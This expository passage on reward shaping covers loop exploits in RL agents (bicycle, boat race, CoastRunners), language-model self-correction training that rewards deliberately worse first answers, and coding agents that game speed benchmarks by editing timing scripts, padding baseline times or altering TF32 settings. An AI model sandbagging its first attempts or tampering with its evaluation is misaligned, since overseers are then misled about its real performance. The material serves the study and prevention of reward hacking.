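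A reward that subtracts more for losses than it adds for gains isn't potential-based either. Suppose a robot gains 1 point for each unit of cleanliness added and loses 2 for each unit lost. It now loses points if it makes a mess and cleans it up, as it should. But suppose it has to move a sofa to clean behind it, and the exposed dust lowers the cleanliness score from 60 to 20 before cleaning raises it to 80. Without discounting, the robot would gain 60 points and lose 80, so it leaves the sofa where it is. If gains and losses counted equally, it would earn 20 points for the job.

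The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about which states can follow which. As far as the designer knows, a robot could jump from any room to any other. Designers usually know more than that, so Jenner and colleagues proved the result under a weaker assumption. They assumed only that, wherever two next states are possible, the designer can't rule out an environment in which different actions lead to them. A designer who knows that a robot moves on a grid, but not where the walls are, still has no other added reward that is safe in every case.

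A designer who knows the probability of every outcome can change the rewards in more ways without changing which policies are best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all of these changes. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, the designer can add 3 points for one and subtract 3 for the other, because the average stays the same. This depends on the probabilities being exactly right. If the state with the added points actually comes up 60 per cent of the time, the action gains an unearned 0.6 points on average.

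### When the episode ends

Most training uses episodes that end, so the term γ^T·Φ_T doesn't disappear. If an agent's only reward is the undiscounted difference, its only incentive is to raise the final score. When the difference is added to a task reward, the remaining term distorts incentives, because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent starts from a potential of 0 and can reach either of two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent's return is 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore chooses the state with no reward whenever the discount factor γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, and nearly every discount factor in use is higher than that.

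His solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero. The shaping reward on the last step is then −Φ(now), which takes back the agent's remaining potential. In an undiscounted task, a robot that has raised its score from 0 to 100 loses 100 points of shaping reward as the episode ends. Its shaping reward for the episode has to total zero, because the task reward is supposed to reward success.

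Omitting the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had once proposed, fails because the states just before the end may have unequal potentials, and the agent would keep that difference. He allows one exception to the zero rule: in an undiscounted task where the agent always reaches some goal, all the goals may share the same non-zero potential, since it then adds the same amount to every return. The 9 at the end of Klassen's row is harmless for this reason.

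If training cuts every episode off after H steps, any state can be the last, including ones the designer may not expect. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the resulting bias as γ^H times the potential of that last state. With γ = 0.99, an agent keeps about 37 per cent of its final potential after 100 steps, but less than a hundredth of one per cent after 1,000, so the bias matters mainly in short episodes. To remove it entirely, the designer must treat the potential as zero wherever the episode stops, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in other episodes.

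That correction has a drawback, which *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes for tasks where the only reward comes from reaching a goal. With zero potential at the end, every episode that misses the goal has the same total, whether the agent stopped one step short or never moved. Rewards at individual steps still guide the agent, but the totals don't show which failed episodes came closer to the goal. The paper's method deliberately keeps non-zero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee for a more informative signal.

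With several agents, a non-zero final potential can change which outcomes are stable. Grześ uses a two-step game in which the first agent can either take 9 points or continue to a second step, where matching choices earn 10 and mismatched choices lose 10. Without the potential, the mismatch is unstable because the first agent would do better by taking the 9. A large enough potential on the mismatched outcome makes it stable, because neither agent can then gain by changing its choice alone.

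### Scores that change during training

In many systems the score comes from an estimate that improves as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the cancellation survives if each score in the difference is the one that applied when the agent arrived in that state. The reward for a step is then

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times of arrival in the two states. Suppose a state scores 50 when the agent arrives and the estimate drops to 40 before it leaves. The agent must pay 50 on leaving, because that is the amount the earlier step credited. If the program looks up the current estimate and charges 40, the agent keeps 10 points for nothing. The potential doesn't have to settle down for the proof to work, and it may even change at random forever.

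Recent methods rely on this result. For example, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that handles images and text to help score states, keeps improving the scores throughout training, and sets the potential of final states to zero. Devlin and Kudenko show that Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds when the scores change during training, because a first guess can't include later changes. For a single agent that still meets the usual conditions for learning an optimal policy, the difference affects only how it explores.

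Many learning programs store past steps and reuse them, which makes it harder to keep the timing right. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the program uses the current estimate to recalculate only the later state's score, the terms don't match and the proof fails. If it recalculates both states' scores, the rewards are consistent at that moment, but the learner faces a series of slightly different problems as the estimate changes, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it will learn from them.

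Such proofs are easy to get wrong, as one published method shows. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential from arbitrary advice, such as a bonus for moving right or down in a grid. This potential depended on the action as well as the state, so the amount left over after cancellation could favour some actions over others. They argued that the leftover was the potential at the start of training, which they set to zero. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found that it is the potential when the agent chooses an action, which is no longer zero once learning has begun. Bad advice could therefore lead the agent to a worse policy. The original experiments did not reveal this because they tested only good advice. When Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning, so they proposed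 influencing the agent's choices directly and gradually reducing that influence to zero.

Other methods also take back rewards that are not differences, such as bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 method called Generalized Reward Matching, which lets the agent receive any bonus as long as later steps subtract all of it before the episode ends. Because later rewards are discounted, the amount subtracted must be larger than the bonus. At γ = 0.9, canceling a bonus of 10 points five steps later means subtracting 16.9. The size of each subtraction can depend on what the agent has already done but not on what it does next.

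*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) drops the requirement of full repayment. Its method adjusts each bonus using the agent's estimates of the task reward, so that an action that is worse for the task never earns a higher total reward than a better one. This works in tasks without a fixed end and allows the total bonus to depend on the agent's behaviour. According to Bahrpeyma, the guarantee assumes that the agent follows only stable policies once training has converged.

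## Reported cases in trained agents

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether agents in training find a cycle that gains reward. They gave agents the same information, their straight-line distance to a goal, under two reward rules. Some agents earned a bonus for every move that brought them closer and lost nothing for moving away. Others received the potential-based difference, which also penalizes moving away.

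### The same distance signal under two rules

The agents had to cross a small grid from one corner to the opposite one in MiniGrid, a set of simple navigation environments. The barrier was a wall in one task and a line of lava in the other, each with a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no task reward. The map changed with every episode. Reaching the goal earned just under 1 point, slightly less for each extra step, and an episode lasted at most 324 steps. The agents had no memory and saw only a square of seven by seven cells, or five by five in some runs.

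All the agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used existing MiniGrid settings and changed only the reward. They trained 160 agents for 3 million steps each, with ten agents for each combination of reward, task and view. They registered the conditions, measures and main statistical tests in advance, so they could not choose a favourable comparison afterwards.

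The table gives the results for the larger view. The shortest-path bonus is also potential-based, but it measures distance along a route through the gap.

| Bonus during training | Final success, wall | Final success, lava | Runs that never learned the task | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 1 of 20 | 23% |
| Straight-line, potential-based | 97% | 61% | 3 of 20 | 53% |
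| Shortest-path, potential-based | 98% | 93% | 0 of 20 | 29% |
| Straight-line, increase-only | 0% | 0% | 20 of 20 | 8% |

All ten agents trained without a bonus learned the wall task, so the increase-only bonus made agents fail at a task they could otherwise learn. When the researchers had the agents always take the action they rated best, those trained with this bonus went in circles in at least 99.7 per cent of episodes.

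Loops alone are weak evidence of a bad incentive, because an agent without memory that can't find the gap may also wander in circles. Some such agents did so on the lava task without any bonus. The bonus totals are stronger evidence. An increase-only agent that ran out of time collected 11.0 to 11.5 points of bonus, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 under the potential-based rule.

An agent pacing between two neighbouring cells can earn at most about 6.4 points in an episode, so to earn those 11 points the agents must have found longer loops, which waste fewer actions on turning. Walking three cells out and three back, for example, takes ten actions and can earn about 11.5 points in 324 steps. The agents failed at the task because they had learned to collect more reward by looping than by reaching the goal. Spread evenly over the episode and discounted at γ = 0.99, 11 points are worth about 3.3,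 while going straight to the goal is worth about 1.8, including the bonuses on the way.

The experiment didn't test the plain difference in distance without the discount correction, so the two rules it compared differ in that correction as well as in the penalty for moving away. However, the correction is at most a hundredth of a point per step. It is also positive here, which slightly rewards lingering, so it can't explain why the potential-based agents looped less.

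### Deaths and loops under the potential-based bonus

The potential-based bonus preserved the best policy, as the shaping theorem guarantees, but it did not make learning reliable. The straight-line version showed no clear advantage over no bonus on either task, and with the smaller view it slowed learning on the wall task. A straight line to the goal often points at the barrier, while the shortest path points at the gap. On the lava task, the success rate averaged over training was 0.84 with the shortest-path bonus and 0.56 with none. That difference was barely statistically significant, but a similar one was clearer with the smaller view.

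The bonus also led more agents into the lava early in training. With the smaller view, 58 per cent of early episodes ended in lava under the straight-line bonus, compared with 19 per cent under no bonus. The score was −1 at the start and rose towards zero near the goal, and the theorem requires a score of zero wherever an episode ends. Lava ends the episode, so stepping into it raises the agent's score to zero at once. Halfway to the goal, that step earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the total bonus is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, but only the goal brings the task reward. A fully trained agent therefore has no reason to choose lava, while an agent early in training has not yet learned this. Lowering the score of cells next to the lava did not help.

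The increase-only agents died least often, probably because dying would have ended the reward they got from looping. An agent can therefore score well on a safety metric even though it has abandoned its task.

On the wall task with the smaller view, some agents with the shortest-path bonus also got stuck in loops. Three of ten never learned the task, although every agent without a bonus did. In those three runs, an episode that ran out of time earned about 2.5 to 2.8 points in total before discounting, compared with 2.1 for one that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small reward for lingering was the cause. They raised every score by one point except at final states, which turned that reward into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, and looping was about as common as before.

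The cause is unknown. One possibility is that an agent with a small view can't reliably estimate its future reward, because the bonus depends on a position it can't see. Another is the program's automatic rescaling of rewards. The researchers tested neither explanation. They also designed the experiment with raised scores after seeing the first failures, so ten runs give only a rough indication.

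The experiment used only two small tasks and one algorithm, but it shows that an increase-only bonus can make learning fail completely. The same distance signal need not cause this failure if the agent also loses points for moving away. All twenty runs with the increase-only bonus failed, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment gives no estimate of how often such bonuses fail elsewhere. The researchers did not tune the algorithm for each reward, and they tried only one size of increase-only bonus. At a tenth of that size, the loops would be worth about 0.3 points and the direct route about 0.9, so the agent would score more by finishing. A designer who adds a small bonus to a large task reward may therefore never notice the fault.

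### The bicycle and the boat race

In the best-known early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set out to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* that Klassen quotes, they explain that they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the task.

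Some later summaries say the bicycle circled the goal, which would make little sense if the agent was rewarded for getting closer. On a circle centred on the goal, the distance never changes, so the bonus is always zero. On a circle around the starting point, with the goal outside it, the bicycle gets closer during half of each lap and farther away during the other half. A lap brings it 40 metres closer if the radius is 20 metres, or 100 metres closer if the radius is 50 metres, and then takes it just as far back.

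The bicycle therefore gains about one metre of progress for every three it rides. Riding straight to the goal gives more progress per metre, but the progress ends when the bicycle arrives. If the goal were 500 metres away and the bonus were proportional to progress, 5 laps of the larger circle or 13 of the smaller would earn the bicycle as much bonus as the whole trip. A bicycle can't reverse, so a circle is a natural way for it to return to where it started.

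The boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* rewards the agent with 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise, which amounts to rewarding only increases in progress around the track. Suppose we measure progress with a score that adds 3 points for each arrow tile the boat passes clockwise and subtracts 3 for each it passes the other way. Entering a tile clockwise raises the score by 3 and earns the same amount in reward, while backing out lowers the score by 3 without a matching penalty.

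Leike and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They measured the behavior they wanted as clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion, a number the agents never saw. Agents trained with both algorithms learned to collect a high reward, but they moved back and forth on the track instead of completing it. The averages exclude the worst quarter of the runs, so this behavior doesn't come from agents that failed to learn.

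Laps and dithering earn the same reward, but dithering is probably easier to find, because the agent has to learn the right move in only two squares instead of all eight. Even a small penalty for backing out of a tile would make laps the better policy. A penalty of the full 3 points would reduce the total for dithering from 50 points to −100 and leave the total for laps at 50.

More recently, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) used this kind of reward to train ten well-behaved agents on the same track. The agents were trained on net progress, with a reward for each clockwise move and a penalty for each counter-clockwise one. The experiment avoided the tile reward because an agent trained on it alone finds the exploit without help. It wasn't designed to compare the rewards, but it supports the diagnosis, since the agents could race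 properly once moving backwards was penalized.

Leike and colleagues point out that the fault can be understood as the reward not being potential-based, but a potential that depended only on the boat's position would not fix it. A full lap ends where it began, so without discounting, the potential-based rewards would add up to zero for a lap, just as they do for moving back and forth. The designer wants the agent to complete laps, so the score has to count them, which means that the state must include how far the boat has travelled as well as where it is.

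### The soccer player and the lagoon

A soccer program reportedly received a reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible. Writers usually credit this story to Ng, Harada and Russell's paper on shaping. It concerns work by David Andre and Astro Teller, but their own published account does not include the episode, so the story is weaker evidence than the bicycle or the boat race.

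*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a reward that would make constantly touching the ball a poor strategy. Andre and Teller evolved teams of eleven simulated soccer players by repeatedly recombining and altering the programs of successful teams. Because beginners almost never score a goal, they also gave credit for getting near the ball and for kicking it. A kick counted only if the player saw the ball roll a minimum distance, just beyond kicking range. A player who tapped the ball and stayed beside it would earn nothing for the tap.

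Andre and Teller also made each kind of success worth more than all the lesser kinds combined. The credit for kicking could never exceed a hundredth of a point, while a goal was worth a whole point and a win was worth 20 points more than a tie. They point out that once a team learns to score goals, the smaller credits have no noticeable effect. Any incentive to keep kicking for its own sake would therefore mainly affect teams that could not yet score.

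*Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) describes a soccer robot that is rewarded for changes in distance instead of touches. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the ball and for moving the ball closer to the goal, with 10 points for getting it across the line. It normally loses reward for moving away from the ball. The designers make an exception after a successful dribble, because a ball that rolls towards the goal also rolls away from the robot.

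In principle, this exception allows the robot to earn reward by repeating a small cycle. It could knock the ball forward without a penalty for the widening gap, earn reward for catching up, then bring the ball back and start again. Even if it lost all the reward for moving the ball forward, it would keep the reward for catching up. The robot is also penalized for every step and for vigorous movement, and these penalties may well outweigh the reward from the cycle. Still, the example shows how a sensible exception can bring back part of the problem that penalizing losses was meant to solve.

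The most famous case is an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for moving around the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent went round in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

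Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. This fits OpenAI's finding that staying in the lagoon scored more than was possible by completing the course normally. A better learning algorithm would therefore have been more likely to keep the boat there. In the gridworld boat race, by contrast, moving back and forth only tied with the intended behaviour.

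OpenAI suggested learning from human players, who nearly all try to finish the race, and thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. Both remedies add information about the goal that the score left out, and neither depends on finding the loop in advance. OpenAI offered them as research directions, not as fixes it had tried on this agent.

### When an event bonus is an increase-only reward

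A touch, a tile entry and a target hit are events that an agent can repeat. A bonus for such an event amounts to an increase-only reward if and only if some score of the state could produce the same rewards. Any step that earns b points must raise that score by b, and any step that earns nothing must leave it unchanged or lower it.

A bonus for entering a condition is a reward that counts only increases. If the state scores b while the player is touching the ball and zero otherwise, each new touch raises the score by b, and losing contact lowers it without a penalty. The player has to lose contact before it can earn the bonus again. The same is true of a target in CoastRunners if the state scores b while the target is down and zero while it is standing.

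Other event bonuses can't be translated in this way:

- A bonus for every kick, even when the ball is stuck against a wall and nothing moves. The state stays the same, so no score of the state can have risen.
- A bonus for each trip between two depots, in either direction. If the score rises on the way out, it has to fall on the way back, yet both trips pay.
- A bonus for every moment of possession. This is a state-based reward, and the player earns it by keeping the ball, with no need to lose it first.

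The first two bonuses still reward endless repetition, so an event bonus can encourage looping even if it isn't an increase-only reward. Some increase-only rewards, on the other hand, are harmless. For example, if each target stayed down after one hit, the score could never fall, and the agent could collect each bonus only once.

How the rewarded condition resets also matters. The bicycle has to ride away from the goal and the boat has to back out of its tile, so both undo their own progress. In CoastRunners, the game puts the targets back, so the agent earns the next bonus without destroying anything of value, and the harm is that it doesn't finish the race. Forbidding the agent to undo its own work would stop the bicycle from circling, but not the CoastRunners boat.

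The cases sort as follows.

| Case | What pays | What allows it to pay again | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid and the bicycle | Getting closer to the goal | The agent moves away | Nearness to the goal |
| Boat race | Entering a tile clockwise | The agent backs out | Net progress around the track |
| Soccer story | Touching the ball | The player loses contact | Contact with the ball |
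| CoastRunners | Hitting a target | The game replaces the target | Targets knocked down |

In the first two rows, penalizing falls in the score is a sensible fix because the score measures something the designer wants. For the soccer player, a penalty of b for losing contact would stop the repeated touching, but the player could then earn at most b, by touching the ball once and never letting go. It would avoid kicking the ball away, even towards the goal. For the boat in the lagoon, a penalty whenever a target reappeared would cancel the points for hitting it, and the agent would still earn nothing for finishing the race. In both cases, the designer has to choose a different score, such as the position of the ball on the field or of the boat on the course, before deciding how to reward changes in it.

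## When the agent can lower its own starting point

If the reward subtracts decreases in the score as well as adding increases, an agent gains nothing by lowering its score and raising it again, because its undiscounted return is the final score minus the starting score. But if the agent produces the starting score, it can increase its return as much by lowering that score as by raising the final one.

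Suppose an inspector photographs a floor at nine in the morning and again at five, and the cleaning robot's reward is the rise in cleanliness between the two photographs. The robot switches on at eight, when the floor scores 60. If it waits until nine and then cleans the floor to 100, it earns 40 points. If it empties its bag onto the floor at half past eight, lowering the score to 20, and then cleans the floor to 100 after nine, it earns 80. The reward doesn't count the drop from 60 to 20 because it happened before the first photograph.

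An agent asked to write a draft and then improve it can earn more reward by making the first draft bad, without undoing any earlier work. It gains less this way than by repeatedly undoing and redoing its work, because each episode has only one starting point and the agent can lower it only to the bottom of the scale. However, it can do this in every episode, even when there is no time for repeated cycles.

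### A bonus for correcting mistakes

Developers ran into this problem when they trained language models to correct their own answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) introduced a method called SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answers a problem, is told that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. It is told this whether or not the first answer was right, so it has to judge that for itself. Models of the time did this badly. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 per cent of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt but only 41.4 per cent at the second, because it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

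Rewarding correct answers did not solve this. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it almost alone. On the training problems, that strategy can earn as much as learning to find and fix mistakes. Kumar and colleagues therefore made correction more attractive. Let r1 and r2 be the rewards for the two attempts, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They added to the second attempt's reward a bonus of

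α(r2 − r1)

and set α to 10. Repairing a wrong answer earns 10 extra points, spoiling a right one loses 10, and leaving the correctness unchanged earns nothing. This is a symmetric difference reward in which the score is whether the answer is right.

The bonus is used in the second of two training stages. In the first stage, the model learned to give better second answers while a penalty kept its first answers close to those of the original model. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics problems with one part removed at a time.

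| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 4.4 points |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | 2.6 points |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | 2.2 points |

The first attempts were equally accurate with and without the bonus, so the larger gain came entirely from better second answers. The difference was nine of the 500 test problems, which is modest evidence that the bonus helped. There is no sign that it made the first attempts worse.

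It could easily have done so. With the bonus, the rewards for the two attempts add up to

r1 + r2 + 10(r2 − r1) = 11r2 − 9r1.

A model that is wrong and then right would get 11 points, while a model that is right both times would get 2. If training had credited this total to both attempts, it would have strongly rewarded a model that could fix its errors for getting the first attempt wrong.

SCoRe avoids this because it credits each attempt only with its own reward, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. The first attempt earns r1 and nothing from the later bonus, so training favours first answers that are right. By the time the model writes its second answer, the first is fixed, and the model can raise the bonus only by raising r2. This setting appears in an appendix on reward design, but without it the bonus would give the model a reason to make its first answer worse.

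The same algebra, which is not in the paper, shows that the bonus widens the reward differences between second answers without changing their ranking. Once the first answer exists, r1 is fixed, so r2 + 10(r2 − r1) equals 11r2 minus a constant. A right second answer therefore scores 11 points more than a wrong one, instead of 1. On average, the bonus makes the training signal for the second attempt 11 times as strong but leaves the goal of that attempt unchanged.

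Kumar and colleagues also tried a discount factor of 0.8 with α at 1, and the model again stopped correcting itself. The first attempt's return is then r1 + 0.8(r2 + r2 − r1), or 0.2r1 + 1.6r2, so a right first answer still raises the return. With α at 10, the same discount factor would give −7r1 + 8.8r2, and a wrong first answer would earn more than a right one for the same second answer. The weight on r1 is negative whenever α times the discount factor exceeds 1, so a designer has to choose the two together.

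Crediting each attempt separately removes the reward for useful preparation as well as for harmful preparation. The model gets no reward for a first answer that makes the second easier, for example by showing its working so that an error is easy to spot.

### When both attempts share the reward

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, ran into the failure that SCoRe had avoided when they trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write and correct Python programs. SCoRe's first stage did not work for them, probably because models this small rarely revise their answers. When Qwen2.5-1.5B's second answer was wrong, it was almost identical to the first 93 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Penalising changes to the model's first answers during training therefore held back its second answers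 too, and training collapsed.

Their alternative, called CoCoS, scores each attempt by the share of automatic tests that the program passes. For two attempts the reward is

R = (r2 − r1) + γr1.

Here γ is a weight on the first attempt's score, not a discount on later rewards as it is elsewhere. CoCoS also differs from SCoRe by using all of R to train both attempts.

With γ at 0, only the difference r2 − r1 is left. Cho and colleagues report that training then raised this difference "often by deliberately decreasing" r1. Their evidence is a set of learning curves. Nobody examined the model's intentions, so "deliberately" describes the direction in which training pushed it. Still, this is the predicted behaviour in a real training run, under a reward that deducts the full amount of any decline.

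With γ at 1, the reward is r2, and the models did not learn to correct themselves, much as in SCoRe's early experiments. With γ at 2, the reward is r1 + r2, which favours a good first attempt, but training became unstable. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling which attempt had earned the total. They settled on γ = 0.5. Qwen2.5-1.5B then solved 45.0 per cent of the test problems at the first attempt and 54.2 per cent at the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 11.0 per cent of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.8 per cent.

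Those are good results, but they don't show that the incentive has gone. Collecting the terms, a step the paper leaves out, gives

R = r2 − (1 − γ)r1.

For any γ below 1, the first attempt's score still has a negative weight. A better first attempt therefore increases R only if it raises the second attempt's score by more than 1 − γ for each point gained on the first. The table shows R when each program passes either all its tests or none.

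| First attempt | Second attempt | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

At γ = 0.5, a model that fails and then succeeds earns twice as much as one that is right both times. Why, then, did the first attempts hold up? The likely answer is that these models depend heavily on their first answer when they write the second. Let p be the chance of a right second answer after a right first one, and q the chance after a wrong first one. A right first answer is worth p − (1 − γ) on average and a wrong one is worth q, so being right first pays when

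p − q > 1 − γ.

The published figures for the trained Qwen model give rough values for p and q. Its first answer was right 45.0 per cent of the time, and it kept the right answer in 43.2 of those 45.0 points, so p is about 96 per cent. It corrected 11.0 of the remaining 55.0 points, so q is 20 per cent. The gap between p and q is 76 points, well above the 50 needed when γ = 0.5. With γ at 0, the gap would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. This is consistent with the fall in r1.

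However, this estimate makes the reward look harder to game than it is. Models tend to get easy problems right on both attempts and hard ones wrong on both, so part of the gap comes from the problems and would remain whatever the model wrote first. The gap also shrinks as a model gets better at correcting itself. If Qwen had repaired half of its wrong answers and kept the same share of its right ones, the gap would be 46 points, and failing first would earn it more reward. A setting of 0.5 therefore suits models that are weak at correcting themselves, but it would reward a much stronger model for holding back on its first attempt.

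The same test shows how much SCoRe depends on crediting the two attempts separately. If it had trained both attempts on the total of 11r2 − 9r1, a right first answer would have raised the expected total only if the gap exceeded 9/11, or about 82 points. Its published results imply a gap of about 83 points on mathematics, just above that threshold, but only about 62 on a coding test.

Gains between attempts can mislead people as well as training algorithms. In one comparison, Cho and colleagues trained only the second attempt, using first attempts collected in advance. With DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the score rose 19.0 points between attempts, from 36.4 to 55.4 per cent. With CoCoS, it rose only 12.2 points, from 48.2 to 60.4 per cent. The version with fixed first attempts had the larger gain but scored lower on both attempts.

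An agent can benefit from a poor start even when no reward is based on improvement. *PAG* (2025) describes a model that answers a question, checks its own answer, and revises it if the check finds a mistake. Normally each step has its own reward. In one experiment, the first answer had no reward of its own and was instead credited with the reward for the check that followed. The model was then free to give arbitrary first answers, which were easy to label correctly as wrong, and it ended up almost always judging its answer wrong.

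Recent training schemes tend to avoid subtracting the first attempt's score. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives each of two attempts its own reward for being correct. A wrong second answer still earns 0.1 if it differs from the first, which discourages the model from repeating itself without giving it a reason to fail. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write programs for graphics processors, combines the first attempt's score with the best score of any attempt, including the first. Lowering the first score therefore can't by itself raise either part.

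### Baselines the agent can and cannot move

A baseline is the level from which improvement is measured. Subtracting one is routine in training language models, and usually harmless. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) describes a common version called GRPO. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, then divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

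The model writes the whole group, but it can't profit by lowering the group's average with bad solutions. A bad solution raises the others relative to the average, but training also makes that bad solution less likely. The differences from the average always sum to zero, so a group gains nothing by containing failures. If every solution is equally bad, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In CoCoS, failing on purpose and then repairing the failure can increase the reward because both steps belong to one sample and share one reward.

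CoCoS also subtracts an average, the mean reward of the other samples for the same problem. Suppose one of two samples is wrong and then right, and the other is right both times. At γ = 0.5 their rewards are 1 and 0.5, which become +0.5 and −0.5 after the subtraction. Training will therefore make the repaired failure more likely and the two right answers less likely. The average of the other samples is a sound baseline, but subtracting it can't correct a reward that already contains a bad baseline.

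A frozen model, whose weights stay fixed during training, also provides a baseline that the agent can't lower. So does a fixed reference program, as long as the agent can't edit it or interfere with its measurement. Setlur and colleagues' method for rewarding steps of reasoning is a less obvious case, because the model writes the steps that later steps start from. But the first measurement comes from the bare problem, before the model has written anything, so a bad early step loses as much reward as repairing it can win back.

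Two-attempt training could use the same idea and assign a score of zero to the state before the first attempt. The first attempt would earn r1 − 0 and the second r2 − r1, for a total of r2. The agent would then have no reason to fail the first attempt on purpose, but this reward is the same as CoCoS with γ = 1, the setting under which the models never learned to correct themselves. Making the total depend only on r2 closes the loophole, but it also removes the extra incentive for correction that the designer wanted the difference to provide. SCoRe keeps that incentive by changing which attempt gets the credit.

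Subtracting a baseline that the agent can't affect from its reward may steady the learning or make the results easier to read, but it doesn't give the agent a better goal. If the agent can affect the baseline, the subtraction adds a reason to lower the baseline. Managers and schools whose targets depend on their own past results have the same incentive.

### Slowing the program to be beaten

This incentive appears in everyday engineering when an agent is asked to make a program faster. Its score is the old running time divided by the new one. (Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference.) The agent can raise the ratio by speeding up its own version or by slowing down the original program used as the reference, and the second may take only one line of code.

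*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to make a matrix multiplication program run four times as fast. The agent reads the script that measures performance, cuts the number of timing runs from ten to two, and adds 50 milliseconds to the baseline time. It makes only a superficial change to the program. The reported speed-up is 5.1×, of which Thaman attributes 4.7× to the changes in the script. The constant delay has such a large effect because the programs are so quick. If a program takes 10 milliseconds both before and after, adding 50 to the first figure produces a reported speed-up of 6× even though the program is no faster.

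The example is a synthetic reconstruction of patterns that recurred across the benchmark's runs, so its numbers don't come from one recorded episode. Across the 13 models tested, between 0 and 13.9 per cent of runs contained an exploit, depending on the model. Tampering with code or settings used in the evaluation, a category much broader than slowed baselines, accounted for 19 per cent of the exploits. Running the grader outside the agent's reach and protecting its files reduced exploits of all kinds from 6.5 to 3.8 per cent of runs, and three further precautions reduced that to 0.8 per cent.

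An agent can also slow the reference more subtly, without changing the timing script. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had language models write kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. They timed the kernels against a reference in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Some kernels tried to change numerical settings that apply to the whole process. One such setting controls TF32, a number format that makes matrix multiplication faster but less precise. If a kernel switches TF32 off and the reference runs next in the same process, the reference slows down. Tam and colleagues therefore restore the required settings before timing the reference, and reject kernels that change prohibited settings.

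This is the closest recent report to an agent weakening its own baseline, but the evidence is limited. The paper shows that models try to change settings the comparison depends on, but not how often they do so to slow the reference. The same kind of change can also make the agent's kernel faster by lowering its precision, and the paper doesn't separate the two aims or count the attempts.

An agent could gain a lot by slowing the reference its kernels are timed against. The usual reference for these tasks ran without TF32. When *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) switched TF32 on, the average speed-up of GPT-5.5's kernels on one group of problems fell from 1.67× to 0.88×, so on average they were slower than the reference. The reference had been slow because of the benchmark's own setting, and the model had not tampered with it. But an agent that could turn TF32 off for the reference alone would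 nearly double its apparent speed-up on those problems.

Benchmark designers have responded by defining the baseline more carefully. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) rebuilds the original source code with the best standard build settings and uses that version as the baseline if it is faster than the unmodified program, so an agent gets no credit for just switching on a standard option. *FastKernels* (2026) specifies the exact version of every library that its reference programs use.

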